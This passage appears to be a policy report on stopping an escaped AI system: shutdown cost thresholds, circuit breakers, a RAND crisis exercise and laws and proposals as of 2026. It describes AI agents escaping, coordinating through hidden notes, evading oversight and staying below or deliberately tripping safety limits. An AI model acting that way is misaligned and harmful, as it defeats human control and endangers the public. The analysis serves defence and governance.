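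Rahwan and coauthors (2021) use mathematical limits to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. If a perfect checker could tell whether any program would harm people, someone could give it a program that does harm only after finishing some other calculation. The checker's answer would reveal whether that calculation finishes, which Turing showed no program can do in general. This argument has the same weakness as those from computational hardness, because it concerns all possible programs. An engineer can keep a particular program from operating a circuit breaker by using one that only a human hand can move, without predicting everything the program might do.

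The RAND reply is convincing about protecting a few well-chosen things, such as a manual breaker, a shutdown order or the permits that robots need to keep working. It is weakest as a defence of a whole society, which has far more openings than anyone can guard. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present it as a hypothesis and promise only that it would slow the system, make its task harder and improve the chance of detecting it. People would also have to build these defences in advance. If a much more capable system had already spread and taken over equipment before they existed, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be right about the result.

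### Food, water and power

Leaders may hesitate to order a blackout that could kill thousands of people, even when waiting would be worse. The North American power cut of August 2003 affected about 50 million people. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it led to about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where it lasted little more than a day. A shutdown of several weeks would also stop water pumps, spoil food and medicines, and outlast the fuel for hospital generators.

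Gruetzemacher therefore recommends reducing in advance the harm that a shutdown would cause. Besides saving lives, this would make leaders more willing to order one, which would give a system that weighed its chances more reason to take the threat seriously. It would not deter agents as single-minded as those of July 2026. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. Officials also gave resilience priority in a crisis exercise run by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) and reported in *Infinite Potential*.

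Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2025) modelled a worldwide loss of infrastructure and found that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their imports of four staple crops. Switzerland and Finland store several months' supply of some staples, and Sweden advises households to prepare to manage for a week without help. Most countries do far less, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no state has acted on the research into global food disasters.

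Regaining control of a power grid depends largely on whether people can still operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled substations. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored supply within about six hours. Restoring a more automated grid might have taken longer, because fewer people would have known how to do it by hand. Gruetzemacher proposes that every large power system should have a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass through a computer, and that restarting should require two people on site.

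Separate supply lines for water pumps, hospitals and cold stores would also help, because a government could then black out a city's data centres and offices without shutting down those services. A hidden copy of the system could still run through a blackout on a hospital generator that also powers servers, or on solar panels and batteries in people's homes. Emergency power should therefore go first to pumps, refrigerators and ventilators, and to general-purpose computers only after someone has checked them.

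## Who would decide to shut it down, and would they act in time?

Someone has to order a shutdown, probably before the facts are clear. In 2025 RAND rehearsed that decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president in a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times with different groups, 50 people in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

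Each session lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

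The participants' recommendations depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week might rule out the right response a week later.

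The participants suggested measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it. They lacked a list of what to unplug first, an estimate of the harm from unplugging it, and arrangements with the companies that make the machines, many of them foreign. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some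 participants thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack than of what they would do, since nobody in a two-hour discussion has to live with the consequences of a blackout. The organisers also made attribution easier by telling participants the answer after a week in the scenario. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the first theft to learn that the agents were its own, even though it had the records. A government would probably need the developers' help because, as many participants noted, most AI experts work for private companies. One of those companies might have developed the escaped system, which would give it an interest in some other explanation.

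Participants also wanted a back channel to China for this kind of emergency. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China in September 2026. Such a hotline could save days if each side had already decided what to do after a call.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, s the chance that a shutdown would work, H the harm it would then prevent and C the cost of the shutdown itself. On average, a shutdown is worth ordering when

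p·s·H > C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C/(s·H). As an illustration with invented figures, take a shutdown that costs $50 billion, has a 50% chance of working and would prevent $1 trillion of harm. The threshold is

50 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.1

so the government should act once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real.

A government that always ordered a shutdown at exactly a 10% chance of a real threat would be wrong nine times out of ten. Ten shutdowns would cost $500 billion. On average, one of them would address a real threat, and its 50% chance of preventing $1 trillion of harm would be worth $500 billion, enough to justify the cost of all ten. But the first six shutdowns would have a 53% chance of all being false alarms. Few leaders would stay in office after six false alarms, and the public might not cooperate with a seventh shutdown.

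Cheaper measures can be justified with much less evidence. If isolating a suspicious data centre cost $500 million and had only a 10% chance of stopping the system, the threshold would be 0.5%. This is a good reason to start with small measures, even if they will probably fail, as long as they don't use up time needed for larger ones.

The rule works badly when the possible harm is enormous. If H were $100 trillion, a little less than the world's annual output, the threshold for the $50 billion shutdown would fall to 0.1%. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so the decision would depend on a guess. The rule also counts only money, so it leaves out the people a blackout would kill.

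Delay raises the threshold, because a spreading system becomes harder to stop. The next table assumes that the chance of success halves every day.

| When the order comes | Chance that it works | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 10% |
| After 1 day | 25% | 20% |
| After 2 days | 12.5% | 40% |
| After 3 days | 6.25% | 80% |
| After 4 days | 3.1% | Not worthwhile even if certain |

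Waiting can still be sensible if it brings better evidence. Suppose a real emergency begins on one day in 1,000, and a monitoring system raises the alarm on 99% of those days and on 1% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a real emergency is only about 9%, because ordinary days are so much more common. A shutdown at that point would lose $5 billion on average. If a second, independent check were equally accurate, a positive result would raise the probability to 91%, far above the new threshold of 20%. If the check took one day, waiting for it and shutting down only if it was positive would be worth about $17 billion on average. If it took three days, the value would drop to less than $1 billion.

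With stronger initial evidence, acting at once becomes the better choice. If officials already thought there was a 50% chance that the threat was real, acting at once would be worth $200 billion, while waiting a day for the same check would be worth $100 billion. These figures exclude any damage done during that day, which would make waiting even worse.

Officials have more reason to delay a shutdown than the country does. Everyone can see the damage from a false alarm and who ordered the shutdown, but a successful shutdown leaves no visible catastrophe to justify it. An official who waits can always say the evidence was unclear. Officials will therefore probably demand more certainty than the expected harms justify, unless someone has set the threshold in advance.

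### Stops that don't wait for a decision

Circuit breakers, the automatic stops that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents, take the decision away from the people on duty. A 2012 failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why this can be necessary. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server began sending large numbers of unintended orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

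Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. The firm had no automatic control to stop trading when its losses or positions passed a set limit. Such a control could have stopped trading without anyone first identifying the fault.

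Stock exchanges have automatic stops. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% pauses it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first pause took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Much shorter pauses can also help. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic five-second halt in one futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices there soon began to recover.

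A badly chosen limit can cause the panic it was meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The breaker closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it.

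Nuclear reactors have a better shutdown design. In a common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. An automatic shutdown cuts power to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure therefore stops the reactor too. Expiring permits for robots work on the same principle.

To reduce false trips, many reactors have four sensors for each important measurement and trip only when at least two of them agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the sensors fail independently, the chance of a false trip is about

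6 × 0.01² = 0.06%

The system misses a real emergency only if at least three of the four sensors fail to detect it. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of missing it, this happens about 0.0004% of the time. So voting reduces both kinds of error. But four AI monitors that run on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them might be little more reliable than a single monitor.

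Even a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system can fail. On February 25, 1983, the one at the Salem plant in New Jersey didn't work, and operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that it had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment. An automatic stop therefore needs regular tests and a manual backup.

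A developer could set similar limits on the number of instances, their spending, or the data they send out. OpenAI had meant its ExploitGym agents to work alone, so the right limit on messages between them was zero. A circuit breaker that counted messages would have stopped them without anyone needing to understand their plans, but someone would first have had to think of counting messages.

An adversarial system that knows a breaker's limit can stay just below it. It might also trip the breaker deliberately, for example to disconnect the people investigating it. A breaker that cuts off a research test can be strict, because little depends on the test, but one that cuts off a hospital or a power station needs a safe way to keep essential work going. The reactors running at Fukushima in March 2011 all shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept giving off heat, and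 three cores melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling.

### When people can no longer afford to stop

In the earlier illustration, the shutdown cost $50 billion. If companies and public services came to depend on AI so heavily that it cost $500 billion, the threshold would be

500 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 1

and a shutdown would only break even if the government were completely certain of the threat. If the cost rose further, no amount of evidence would justify one. The AI system would not have become more dangerous or resisted anyone. People would have removed their own option to stop it, one purchase at a time.

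*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), extends this idea to society as a whole. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People therefore have influence even without formal power, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems do this work more cheaply, people lose that influence, and their votes and consumer choices become less effective too.

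The losses can reinforce one another. Suppose the imaginary delivery business replaces its human schedulers because its rivals have done so. It then has more money for lobbying, and a government that gets most of its taxes from AI-run firms has good reason to listen. News and entertainment written by AI might make the change seem normal. Each decision could be sensible for whoever makes it, without anyone planning to take power from humans. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because some of their governments have been able to ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

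There are good objections to the argument that people would lose power if AI replaced their work. People can keep power without working, as pensioners do through their savings and votes. The mechanisation of farming removed most agricultural jobs in rich countries, but political rights generally expanded in the same period. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them to explain where things were heading and to help organise a response. The argument also lacks a measure that would show when disempowerment had become irreversible.

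The farming comparison is weaker than it looks, because the displaced workers moved into jobs where employers still needed them. Savings and votes also depend on enforcement by courts, police and armies, which in the past were made up of people who could refuse to cooperate. A faithful AI adviser might not help much either, because it could correctly warn each firm that it will go bankrupt unless it automates, even if all the firms would prefer that none of them automated.

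Still, permanent disempowerment would require people to fail to reverse the trend at every stage, including the early ones when reversal is easy. That seems much less certain than the narrower claim that competition can make an AI system too useful to switch off. This problem is also easier to measure. A government could estimate each year what a one-day shutdown of AI would cost each essential service, and require a service to keep human staff or another backup if its cost rose too far.

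### Who could order a shutdown today?

Most AI laws and agreements require companies to assess risks or report incidents, but very few give anyone the power to stop a system that is already running.

The United States has no federal law written for shutting down a rogue AI. The White House used export controls to have Anthropic's new models taken down in June 2026, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, is still a bill. Among older emergency powers, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Lawyers would have to decide during the emergency whether a rogue AI counts as a threat of war and how the law applies to the modern internet.

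Britain's general emergency powers are wider. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy, money or communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government used this power in the Act's first 20 years. The Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the regulator to suspend a network to protect public safety. Neither law was written with AI in mind, and neither requires a developer to tell the government if its system escapes. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. Ministers could therefore have enough power to order a shutdown but find out about the escape too late.

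The European Union comes closest to having a power designed for AI. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The power applies to products on the European market. It is much less clear that it would cover a model a company runs only for its own research, such as the one responsible for most of the July attack.

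California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would not have met that definition because it injured nobody, but a separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The law gives the state no power to shut a model down. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei, whose company supported the law, described it as transparency legislation and called for binding rules like those for aircraft.

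The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must assess risks including loss of control, which the code defines as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They must also report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five.

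However, companies may not report every incident. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and had not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the Act covers may be part of the reason. Such uncertainty is common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules, found that governments still disagree about basic definitions and who the rules should cover.

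Even prompt reports would often arrive too late to help stop a system. If the chance of stopping it halved every day, as in the table above, it would fall from 50% to about 1.6% in the five days that the European code allows for reporting a cyber breach. Reports are more useful for preventing the next incident. To help with the current one, a developer would have to warn the government while its own staff were still working out what had happened.

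### The accord and the Manchester Compact

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report the results to an independent committee of the board. One aim is to keep models from hacking into other systems.

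These layers might well have helped at OpenAI, where the people responsible for security incidents never learned how significant the May sighting was. But the accord is voluntary and gives no outsider the power to stop a model. All four layers consist of checking and reporting. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. According to Mascellino, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

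British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among its elements. Of these, only human intervention concerns stopping a system, and it will have little effect unless the agreement names who can intervene and requires companies to make it technically possible.

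| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What companies must assess or report | Who could stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Safety plans and critical incidents | Nobody new |
| EU AI Act and code | Law, with a voluntary code | Risks, including loss of control, and serious incidents | The Commission, for models on the market |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal checks and outside audits | Nobody new |
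| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Records for investigators | Homeland Security |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Incidents and independent checks | Not yet settled |
| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Risk assessments, tests and audits | The government, by blocking training or release |

### Slowing down before an emergency

Governments would have more time to prepare if AI improved more slowly. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards slowing development without halting training. Each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer.

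A letter that month from the New York State Assembly (2026) similarly called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. It appealed to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond, but it didn't present this as a replacement for government action.

By November Amodei wanted legislation. The proposals included compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. They would also let the government block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each limit. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been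 no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, Sacks had suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic".

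The objection about costs is reasonable, and Amodei does lead a company that could gain from such rules. Legislators could partly address the costs by exempting small developers from the strictest duties, as SB 53 does. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's handling of its early warnings showed that leaving safety to developers is also a problem.

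Companies can slow down without a law, at least for a while. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But nothing obliges other companies to do the same, and Amodei argues that only a law can ensure they all do.

Such rules would also need an agency with the capacity to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier American proposal that would have required a government body called CAISI to evaluate leading models before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could have gone ahead anyway. The requirement would therefore have depended on CAISI having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

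Amodei's plan might not have stopped the July incident. A power to block releases would have made no difference, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. A power to block training might have helped, since the agents left their first notes for one another during training, but only if someone had told the government about the notes. The 60-day waiting period could have ended before OpenAI understood what was happening, because the shutdown came 68 days after the first note.

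Embedded evaluators could have made the most difference, because they might have seen the warnings in May and June and taken them more seriously than the staff did. Under the September plan, however, they would check safety practices, help assess models and report incidents. If they had disagreed with letting the June 27 run continue, they would still have needed someone else to stop it.
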